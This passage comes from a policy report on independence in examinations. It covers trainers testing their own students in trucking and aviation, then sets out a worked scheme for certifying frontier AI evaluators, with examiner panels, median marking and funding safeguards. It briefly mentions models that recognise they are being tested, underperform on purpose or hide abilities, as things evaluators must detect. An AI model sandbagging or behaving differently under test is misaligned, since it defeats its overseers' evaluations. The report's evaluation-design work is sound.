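To drive a heavy truck in the United States, people need a commercial driver's licence, which requires passing a practical skills test. States may authorise driving schools, trucking companies and other outside organisations to give the test. The federal rule (49 CFR 383.75, on FindLaw) bars examiners from testing anyone they have personally taught, but a colleague at the same school may do so. The original 2011 ban covered the whole school until regulators relaxed it in 2013, according to *Third-Party CDL Testing From Trainers OK, Says FMCSA* (Lockridge, 2020).

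The ban applies only to the practical test. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, said in guidance that there were no federal requirements for outside examiners who give the written test. It recommended voluntary safeguards while it worked on a rule.

In 2017 the chain SAGE Truck Driving Schools asked the government to lift the ban on examiners testing their own students. SAGE argued that states had other ways to catch fraud, and that the ban raised costs, delayed tests and worsened a shortage of drivers. FMCSA's *Third Party Commercial Driver's License Testers* (2019) proposed letting each state decide.

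The agency received 95 comments, most of them opposed, and summarised them in the Federal Register's *Third Party Commercial Driver's License Testers; Withdrawal* (2022). A trainer with 22 years' experience wrote that another trainer tests the students "to prevent bias or just passing them along". The Minnesota Trucking Association worried about unintentional bias as well as deliberate favours. All five state licensing agencies that commented objected. Three of them disliked that a state that kept the ban would still have to accept results from states that had lifted it, and so license drivers whose own teachers had passed them.

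Most of the organisations that commented were in favour. Supporters pointed to the extensive existing checks. At least every two years, a state must inspect each outside tester, paying particular attention to examiners whose pass rates are unusually high or low. It must also check each examiner by sending in an undercover applicant, scoring tests alongside the examiner or re-testing some of the drivers she has examined. An opponent replied that such checks deter fraud but do not prevent it, so an unqualified driver could be on the road until somebody found out. The bus company Greyhound said its new drivers could start work sooner if their trainers tested them. That may be true, but an employer might want a quick pass for the same reason.

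Neither side had much evidence. FMCSA asked for figures on how much the bar delayed tests and received none, according to its withdrawal notice. The notice also doesn't compare the pass rates of examiners' own students with those of other applicants. Some outside testers had certainly committed fraud. Lockridge describes an undercover state trooper in Arkansas who passed a "driving test" that was mostly a conversation about his time in the Army. By 2008 an investigation had identified more than 15,000 people suspected of getting their licences fraudulently, mainly through outside testers. But an examiner can take a bribe from a stranger, so these cases are better evidence for inspecting testers than for separating them from their students.

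In December 2020 FMCSA announced a final rule that would have lifted the bar. The rule evidently never took effect, because in March 2022 the agency withdrew the whole proposal and described the practice as still prohibited. It accepted that lifting the bar could have reduced delays, but gave more weight to the objections about integrity and road safety.

The bar appears to still be in force in late 2026, and the government is scrutinizing testers more closely. USDOT's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Duffy, U.S. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin, White House Fraud* (2026) announced a nationwide audit of outside testers and of how states oversee them, but proposed no change to the bar. The department's main evidence was that inspectors had taken more than 28,000 drivers off the road for poor English since June 2025, although skills tests must be in English. That figure does not show who tested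 those drivers, or whether their examiners had also taught them. In October, *FMCSA’s Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that regulators were considering changes to the training of new drivers.

### Flight schools that test their own students

Aviation regulators allow more than trucking regulators do. An American flight school can obtain "examining authority", which lets it recommend its graduates for a pilot certificate without a test from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). eCFR's *Subpart D—Examining Authority* sets the main conditions for a first approval:

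- the school must have held its FAA rating for that kind of training for at least 24 months;
- in the 24 months before it applies, it must have trained at least ten students in the course and recommended them for the certificate or rating;
- at least 90% of them must have passed on the first attempt, with an FAA inspector or an examiner whom the school does not employ;
- the course must meet the FAA's minimum training hours.

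Once approved, the school must use FAA-approved tests that are at least equal to the FAA's own in scope, depth and difficulty. It must stop using a test if it has reason to believe someone has leaked it.

The 90% condition is stricter than the 80% that FAA's *Part 141—Pilot Schools* requires for an ordinary school certificate. It can also keep schools out. FAA's *Ragland Arizona Aero Tech 2016 Legal Interpretation* (2016) responds to a school that said it was being denied authority for missing the rate. But ten students are a small sample. If each of a school's ten students had an 80% chance of passing, the school would still get at least nine passes about 38% of the time, according to the binomial formula that the designers of the nuclear inspectors' test used. If each student had a 95% chance, the school would get at least nine passes about 91% of the time.

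The FAA used to advise its local offices to test at least half of an applicant school's graduates themselves. The offices lacked the resources, so they stopped considering applications. The FAA's *Role of the Flight Standards District Office in Conducting Practical Tests* (2026) renews a 2024 notice that removed the advice. Outside examiners can now give all the tests, although FAA inspectors may still give or observe some.

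A high pass rate with outside examiners is good evidence that a school teaches well, but it does not show that the school will mark honestly once it takes over the testing. The renewal conditions do not repeat the 90% requirement. If a school's teaching got worse after approval and its examiners became more generous, its own pass rate might not change. The FAA could detect this by testing some graduates itself, but the renewal conditions do not require it to.

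The arrangement also depends on an existing independent exam. A company that trains AI evaluators could not earn examining authority this way today, because frontier evaluation has no outside exam against which to measure the company's graduates.

### What makes examiners generous

The Regents results suggest that giving markers less discretion makes inflation harder but not impossible. Inflation was higher in English and social studies than in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions carry more weight. Scores on the June 2001 chemistry exam, which had only multiple-choice questions, still bunched at the pass marks, but much less than scores on similar exams.

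A practical exam for AI evaluators could give examiners more discretion than a school essay does. If a candidate has to explain why a model scored badly on a hacking test, two experts may disagree about whether her explanation is convincing. An examiner who likes the candidate can then decide in her favour without feeling dishonest. A blind test with planted faults would leave less room for such favouritism.

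To lift a candidate over the pass mark, an examiner also needs to know how close the candidate is. New York's markers could see that a student had 63 and work out which essay to reconsider. An examiner who marks a whole red-teaming exam alone and adds up the points could do the same. If different people marked each part and somebody else calculated the total, no marker would know whether an extra point would change the result.

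The evidence on personal ties is mixed. Within a school, teachers were less likely to inflate the scores of students with many absences or a record of bad behaviour, apparently because they used what they knew about individuals. But near-threshold inflation was about five percentage points lower in small schools, where teachers presumably know more of their students. The habits of groups of markers also seem to have mattered. High inflation in a subject tended to continue when the same teachers stayed, but past inflation barely predicted future inflation when all of them had left.

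Personal ties would be harder to avoid in AI evaluation. New York City had hundreds of high schools, so a marker at a central site was unlikely to know the student. AI evaluation is a small field, so an examiner from another organisation may be a friend or former colleague of the candidate, or may recognise her by the methods in an anonymous report.

Bonuses did not appear to increase score inflation in New York. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam results. These schools inflated 41% of near-threshold scores, compared with 44% in the schools without bonuses. Schools under pressure from official ratings did not inflate more than others either, and inflation was common before those ratings existed. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers probably just wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.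 However, they also cite Jacob and Levitt's earlier study of Chicago elementary schools, in which cheating responded strongly to small changes in incentives.

The New York bonuses depended on a whole school's performance, so a single essay mark would rarely have affected anyone's pay. In AI evaluation, the stake in a single result could be much more direct, and not only for companies that sell courses. An evaluation firm with a contract starting next month may need a particular employee to pass this week.

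## A worked scheme for certifying AI evaluators

No certification for frontier evaluators exists yet, so nobody knows how well one would withstand pressure from an employer that urgently needs someone to pass. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a Certified Evaluation Professional credential, which an accredited body would issue and periodically renew. They would model it on the IAPP's AI governance credential, whose multiple-choice exam seems a poor fit for a job that consists largely of running experiments. More usefully, they also want evaluators to take practical proficiency tests.

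Suppose a non-profit certifier builds a credential for AI evaluators under the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. Because it runs no courses itself, the five duties that clause 5.2 places on certifiers that teach apply to it only if a related body does the teaching. The clause's rules on compulsory courses and advertising still apply.

| Step | What the certifier does | Check against clause 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
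| Job analysis | Surveys people who test models, inside and outside developers | The exam's content does not come from a course |
| Prerequisites | Accepts any of four kinds of experience | No course is compulsory |
| Exam | Sets a written paper and a practical test on models with planted faults | Trainers do not see live material |
| Examiners | Appoints panels of three, without anyone who taught the candidate | Stricter than the clause, which accepts controls instead |
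| Decision | Gives it to people who neither taught nor examined the candidate | A separate rule covers this step |
| Renewal | Sets a new practical test every two years | No course replaces the test |

### Defining the job

The certifier first has to decide which job the certificate covers. In this scheme, the job is to design, run and interpret tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An AI safety auditor who mainly checks records and controls would need a different exam.

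Kalkar and colleagues provide a starting list of what an experienced evaluator should be able to do: design an evaluation, apply the methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would add specialist endorsements in six areas, including alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each endorsement would need its own exam, and 200 candidates spread evenly over six exams would give only about 33 results per exam. That is too few for reliable statistics, so the certifier starts with one general credential.

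The certifier then surveys practitioners about the tasks, and developers could shape the exam through their answers without teaching anyone or paying for anything. Suppose 70 developer employees and 30 outsiders reply, and 40% of the employees and 90% of the outsiders call it essential that an evaluator can tell when a model has recognised a test. The overall figure is 55%, so with a cut-off of 60% the exam would leave the task out. If the certifier gave the two groups equal weight, the figure would be 65% and the task would stay in.

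Equal weighting isn't always right, since developers' staff may know more about some tasks. But the certifier should at least look at the two groups separately, and its exam committee should explain why it drops any task that one group considers essential.

### Who may apply

Applicants need one of the following:

- a year spent testing models at a developer;
- a year spent testing them at an outside evaluator or government institute;
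- published research that includes tests of models;
- a portfolio of three evaluations, described in enough detail for somebody else to repeat them.

Each route shows that the applicant has tested models and interpreted the results, and none requires a degree or a course. *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide to the standard from the Irish accreditation board (INAB), similarly notes that competence can be independent of qualification. The portfolio helps people who taught themselves. It also helps former developer staff whose contracts forbid them to show their work, because they can test a public model instead.

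#### Would it be fair to exclude developers' trainees?

An engineer who learned evaluation during two years at developer A would qualify by the first route. If the certifier kept her out to protect the credential's reputation, it would probably breach the standard.

The fair-access rule, clause 4.3.6 in CEN's text, does not mention former employers, and its words "unfairly" and "undue" leave an accreditor some discretion. But a prerequisite has to match the competence the job requires, and having learned at A does not make someone less competent. If A taught her badly, the exam is meant to detect that.

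The certifier could try to get round this by certifying "independent evaluators", which would make independence part of the job, but an evaluator's independence depends on which company she is assessing. She may have a conflict of interest at company A and none at company B, and refusing her the credential would penalise her at both. The certifier could not reject her informally either, because ISO's February 2025 draft limits the certification decision to the scheme's own requirements.

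A code of conduct is a better place to deal with her ties. It could require her to declare them before each assignment and to turn down work at A for a fixed period. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do a narrow technical task as subcontractors while somebody else leads the audit. They would not let a lead auditor hold shares directly in the company, and they note that former staff of private companies may struggle to sell theirs quickly. Until our engineer sold hers, she could not lead an assessment of A, but she could still be certified.

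### What the exam contains

The written paper covers the design of experiments, basic statistics and the reporting of uncertain results. Candidates receive the testing software a month before the practical test, in which they examine ten models. Some of the models have planted faults, such as a hidden ability, as in the blind tests for industrial inspectors. The faults candidates find and their false alarms are scored against an answer key. Three examiners also mark a report in which each candidate explains their conclusions and what they could not establish. Candidates have to pass both tests, so a high written score cannot make up for missing most of the faults.

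#### Knowledge that only developers have

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) doesn't examine credentials, but it explains that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, which would be an obstacle for any exam. If the exam asked how A monitors its unreleased models, A's trainees would have an advantage that other candidates could not overcome by studying. Such questions might also let a certifier with close links to A make A's course compulsory, because there would be no equivalent.

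The certifier therefore leaves out anything that candidates cannot learn from public material. A developer that wants a topic included can publish what candidates need to know, say six months before the exam. A certified evaluator may still arrive at A without understanding A's internal systems, so her employer has to check that she understands them before she starts, as employers of industrial inspectors already do for unfamiliar equipment. The certificate should also state that the exam covers only public material.

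#### Content that goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually change over years, while AI's abilities can change within months. They recommend setting durable goals and letting practices evolve. In this scheme, the task list would include finding out whether a model is underperforming on purpose, but it wouldn't name a technique for doing so. The models in the practical test would change much more often than the task list.

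The certifier has to show that different versions of the exam are equally difficult, and frequent changes make this harder because a new model has no results yet. One solution is to count only eight of the ten models towards the score and use the other two as trials, without telling candidates which they are. If the certifier held four sittings a year with 50 candidates each, every new model would have 50 results before it counted. Two new models at each sitting would be enough to replace all eight within a year.

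Fifty results give only a rough idea of difficulty. If half the candidates found a fault, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The certifier could combine these results with experts' estimates, but its pass mark would be less certain than in an occupation that can reuse questions for years.

### Thirty examiners and 600 sittings

The certifier has 30 qualified examiners. Of these, 12 have ties to developer A, 8 to B and 4 to C, and 6 have no ties to any developer. In one year 200 candidates apply, all taught at A by the same two examiners. Each candidate faces a panel of three, so the year requires 600 examiner sittings.

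The two instructors work with both A and the certifier, which could make A a related body. The instructors could then examine their own students only under controls. Either way, the general conflict-of-interest rules would call for safeguards. Neither set of rules requires the certifier to exclude everyone with ties to A.

| Who may not examine | Examiners left | Sittings each | Share of candidates each examiner sees |
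|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 20 | 10% |
| The two instructors | 28 | About 21 | 11% |
| Everyone with ties to A | 18 | About 33 | 17% |
| Everyone with ties to any developer | 6 | 100 | 50% |

Barring the two instructors gives each of the others between one and two extra sittings a year. The certifier could instead try to persuade an accreditor that the instructors can mark their own students fairly, but it would gain very little.

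Barring everyone with any developer tie would leave six examiners with far more work each. If a sitting takes a day, each would spend 100 days a year on exams, nearly half their working time. They are also the people who could assess any developer without a conflict of interest, and they could not do that while marking. Each would examine half the candidates, so one unusually lenient examiner would affect 100 results. The standard requires a certifier to have access to enough competent people, and an accreditor might doubt that six were enough.

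#### Limiting A's influence on each panel

Barring only the instructors leaves ten examiners with ties to A among the 28. If the certifier chose panels at random, A's associates would have a majority on about 28% of them:

[C(10,2) × 18 + C(10,3)] / C(28,3) = 930 / 3,276 ≈ 28%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. About 57 of the 200 candidates would face such a panel.

The certifier can prevent this by allowing no more than one examiner with ties to A on each panel. If those ten people share one seat on each of the 200 panels, they sit 20 times each, and the other 18 examiners sit about 22 times each. So the limit adds less than one sitting a year to any examiner's workload.

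Using the middle of the three marks works best. Suppose the pass mark for the report is 60, and the two outside examiners give 52 and 58 while A's associate gives 80. The average is 63, a pass, but the middle mark is 58, a fail. One generous examiner can raise the result only as far as the higher of the other two marks. Using the middle mark also protects candidates from an examiner with ties to B who is harsh on a competitor's trainees.

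These panels also provide evidence of bias, because every report gets one mark from an associate of A and two from other people. If the difference between the associate's mark and the other two had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average difference over 200 reports would have a standard error of about 0.6 points (8 / √200), so a general bias of 3 points would be obvious. For a single examiner with 20 reports, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and a 3-point difference could be due to chance.

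Barring all 12 people with ties to A could still be justified. Score inflation in New York's schools disappeared where teachers from other schools took over the marking, and nobody has tested the one-seat limit in the same way. The stricter rule is workable at 33 sittings per examiner, but it might not be in a small specialism. If only four people could examine biosecurity and two of them had taught the candidate, the certifier could not fill a panel of three without using one of her teachers under controls.

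#### Letting a model mark the reports

The certifier could avoid most of these sittings by having an AI model mark the reports. But if A built the model, the certifier would have to check whether it favours A's trainees.

A comparison with blind marking by human examiners could show this. Suppose the examiners give A's trainees 2 points more than other candidates on average, and the model gives them 7 points more. The extra 5 points would suggest that the model gives extra marks for A's methods or writing style. In this example, though, all 200 candidates trained at A, so there is nobody to compare them with. The certifier would first have to collect reports from evaluators who trained elsewhere.

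A model from another developer would avoid the direct conflict, but it might have preferences of its own. With only 21 sittings per examiner, the certifier can leave the reports to people.

### Deciding and renewing

Two members of the certifier's staff who have neither taught nor examined the candidate decide whether to certify her. They see her report, all three marks and the result, and if the marks differ widely they can ask another examiner to read the report. Under ISO's draft, people other than these two must decide any appeal, or at least review and approve the appeal decision. The certifier publishes results on fixed dates, so an employer cannot ask it to hurry one person's result.

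ISO's draft lists factors for certifiers to consider when setting the renewal interval, including changes in technology, the maturity of the field and the risks from an incompetent person. All three are reasons for a short interval for AI evaluators. Two years is a reasonable start, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, the IAPP uses the same interval for one of its privacy credentials.

Short renewal intervals add to the examiners' work. If all 200 candidates passed and came back two years later alongside 200 new ones, full panels for everyone would take 1,200 sittings, or about 43 per examiner with 28 examiners and 200 with six. The certifier therefore renews credentials with a shorter test on newly planted faults, scored from an answer key without a panel.

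Holders may take courses to prepare, but attendance does not replace the test. If the certifier adds an important skill to the scheme between renewals, it must publish how existing holders will show that they have it.

### A developer that pays and teaches

Now suppose A, which still trains candidates, offers to cover the certifier's costs. A funding agreement would probably make A a related body, because A could threaten to stop paying after poor results. Clause 5.2 would then apply in full, and the certifier would have to show that A's money did not affect questions, marks or decisions. That would be difficult if A could withdraw the money at any time.

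An irrevocable grant paid in advance would help. Meta used a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but that the board still depends on Meta for further payments. The certifier might likewise become more cautious as its grant ran out.

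Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled fund for AI evaluations that companies would be legally required to pay into. A separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Some of the money would support proficiency tests and training, so the fund could plausibly support a certifier too.

Even when companies pool the money, each one's share can still be large. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If the six signatories of the White House accord split the certifier's costs equally, each would provide 16.7%. To keep every company at or below 15%, the certifier would have to raise at least 10% of its income elsewhere. To keep them at or below 10%, it would have to raise at least 40% elsewhere. If A also paid the exam fees for its 200 trainees, those payments should count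 towards its share.

### Objections to certifying evaluators

The field may be too young for any certification. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over 66% were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, which makes it hard to analyse the job. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator may correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. An exam on approved techniques could therefore certify people in techniques that don't work.

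The practical test partly avoids this problem, because it scores candidates on whether they find the fault, whatever method they use. If hardly anyone finds a certain kind of fault, that is a useful discovery about the field's methods. Candidates who find planted faults might still miss real ones.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 17024 presents certification as a response to fast innovation and specialisation, and says it can compensate for differences in people's education and training. But it also says that other forms of qualification are sometimes more appropriate. For AI evaluation, the exam should therefore start as a pilot and stay voluntary until there is evidence that people who pass do better work. The certifier would lose little time, since ANAB requires results from real candidates before it accredits an exam.

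#### Are there enough experts?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that first-rate evaluators are scarce because few people combine expertise in a subject, familiarity with how AI fails and skill in designing tests. Ten thousand less expert people could not replace a hundred such evaluators, because most of their questions would be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

This is a good argument about writing the exam, because a small group would have to design the hardest planted faults and the certifier could not easily enlarge it. Marking is less demanding. A competent evaluator with a detailed guide can judge whether a report's evidence supports its conclusions, so the certifier could train more people to do it. Adding 12 examiners with no ties to any developer would raise their number from six to 18 and cut the load on each from 100 sittings to 33. Brundage and colleagues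 suggest academic researchers as a source of new auditors, and these researchers could also serve as examiners.

Certification could also reduce the supply of evaluators, as people feared it would in America's defence cybersecurity programme. But there are so few frontier AI developers that a few dozen certified evaluators could make a real difference.

#### Who would be shut out?

A credential can exclude capable people who lack money, connections or luck. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes auditing as concentrated in well-resourced places and cites research in which evaluators from the Global South were consistently underrepresented. An expensive exam in San Francisco would make this worse. Remote sittings and reduced fees would help, though remote supervision makes cheating harder to prevent. Some good candidates will also fail by chance, as good inspectors do in the nuclear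 industry's blind tests, so the certifier should let candidates who fail retake the exam soon, with different models.

But informal hiring excludes people too. Without an exam, someone who has never worked at a famous laboratory has few ways to prove her skill. A portfolio and a blind test would give her one. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without the credential work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

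The objection becomes much stronger if a law or a large customer makes the credential compulsory. An excellent evaluator who refused to take the exam, or could not afford to, would then lose work that she was already doing well.

### An accredited certificate programme instead

A developer or university could avoid most of these difficulties by offering a certificate programme. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Certificate Programs* (E2659) describes an "essential link" between the issuer's course and its test. In the example, A's two instructors could each mark 100 of the 200 students, and A would need no outside examiners.

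Accreditation would still improve such a course. According to ANSI's *Certificate Program Accreditation Overview*, assessors look for a plan of instruction, a valid and reliable test, and a pass mark that reflects a defined standard of performance. ASTM also requires an advisory group that represents the programme's main stakeholders. If A's group included outside evaluators, they might notice that the course left out an important skill.

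A certificate from A's course may be what the next employer of a new employee or research fellow wants to see, but an evaluator with ten years' experience would waste time taking the course to get it. The issuer must also set a term for which it considers the content current. In AI evaluation that might be a year, but nobody would retest holders when it ended.

A certificate programme could also prepare people for the certification, for example by having students build their portfolios during the course. The certifier would still have to accept portfolios from people who had not taken the course, and could not advertise the course as an easier way to get certified.

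### Accrediting organisations instead

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to approve organisations. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use one. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law does not specify who designates them.

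These laws do not always distinguish clearly between people and organisations. A second Californian law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An analysis of an earlier version, written for the California State Assembly, defined an auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation". Under that definition, someone working alone could register without taking an exam.

| Question | Certifying persons | Certificate programme | Approving organisations |
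|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | Whether someone can do the job | Whether she learned the course | Whether a firm has suitable staff, methods and safeguards |
| Can a trainer mark the test? | Only under controls | Yes | There may be no test |
| What about an expert who has taken no course? | She can sit the exam | She has to take the course | An approved firm can employ her |
| How does it deal with ties to developers? | A code of conduct | It doesn't | Conditions on ownership, income and staff |

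Approving organisations helps keep assessors independent, because a regulator can examine a firm's income, contracts and staff assignments, which an exam doesn't reveal. The regulator can also judge the whole team, which matters because few evaluators have expertise in all three of biology, cybersecurity and interviewing. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each organisation only for particular kinds of work, so a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking ability. An oversight body would review some of each firm's assessments and could order further testing at the firm's expense.

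Kalkar and colleagues would make a firm's approval depend on its staff holding a current certification, so that the regulator need not rely on the firm's word about their skill. If the rule were loosely worded, a firm could satisfy it by employing one certified person and giving the work to others. The rule should at least require whoever leads an assessment to be certified and to sign its findings.

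If there is money for only one system at first, approving organisations is probably the better choice, because the strongest evidence of bias concerns who selects and pays assessors. The regulator could still test skill before a certification exists. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work. A firm might receive a model with a planted fault as if it were an ordinary assignment. The result would show how its staff perform under normal deadlines, wherever they trained, and the same models could later be used in the exam.
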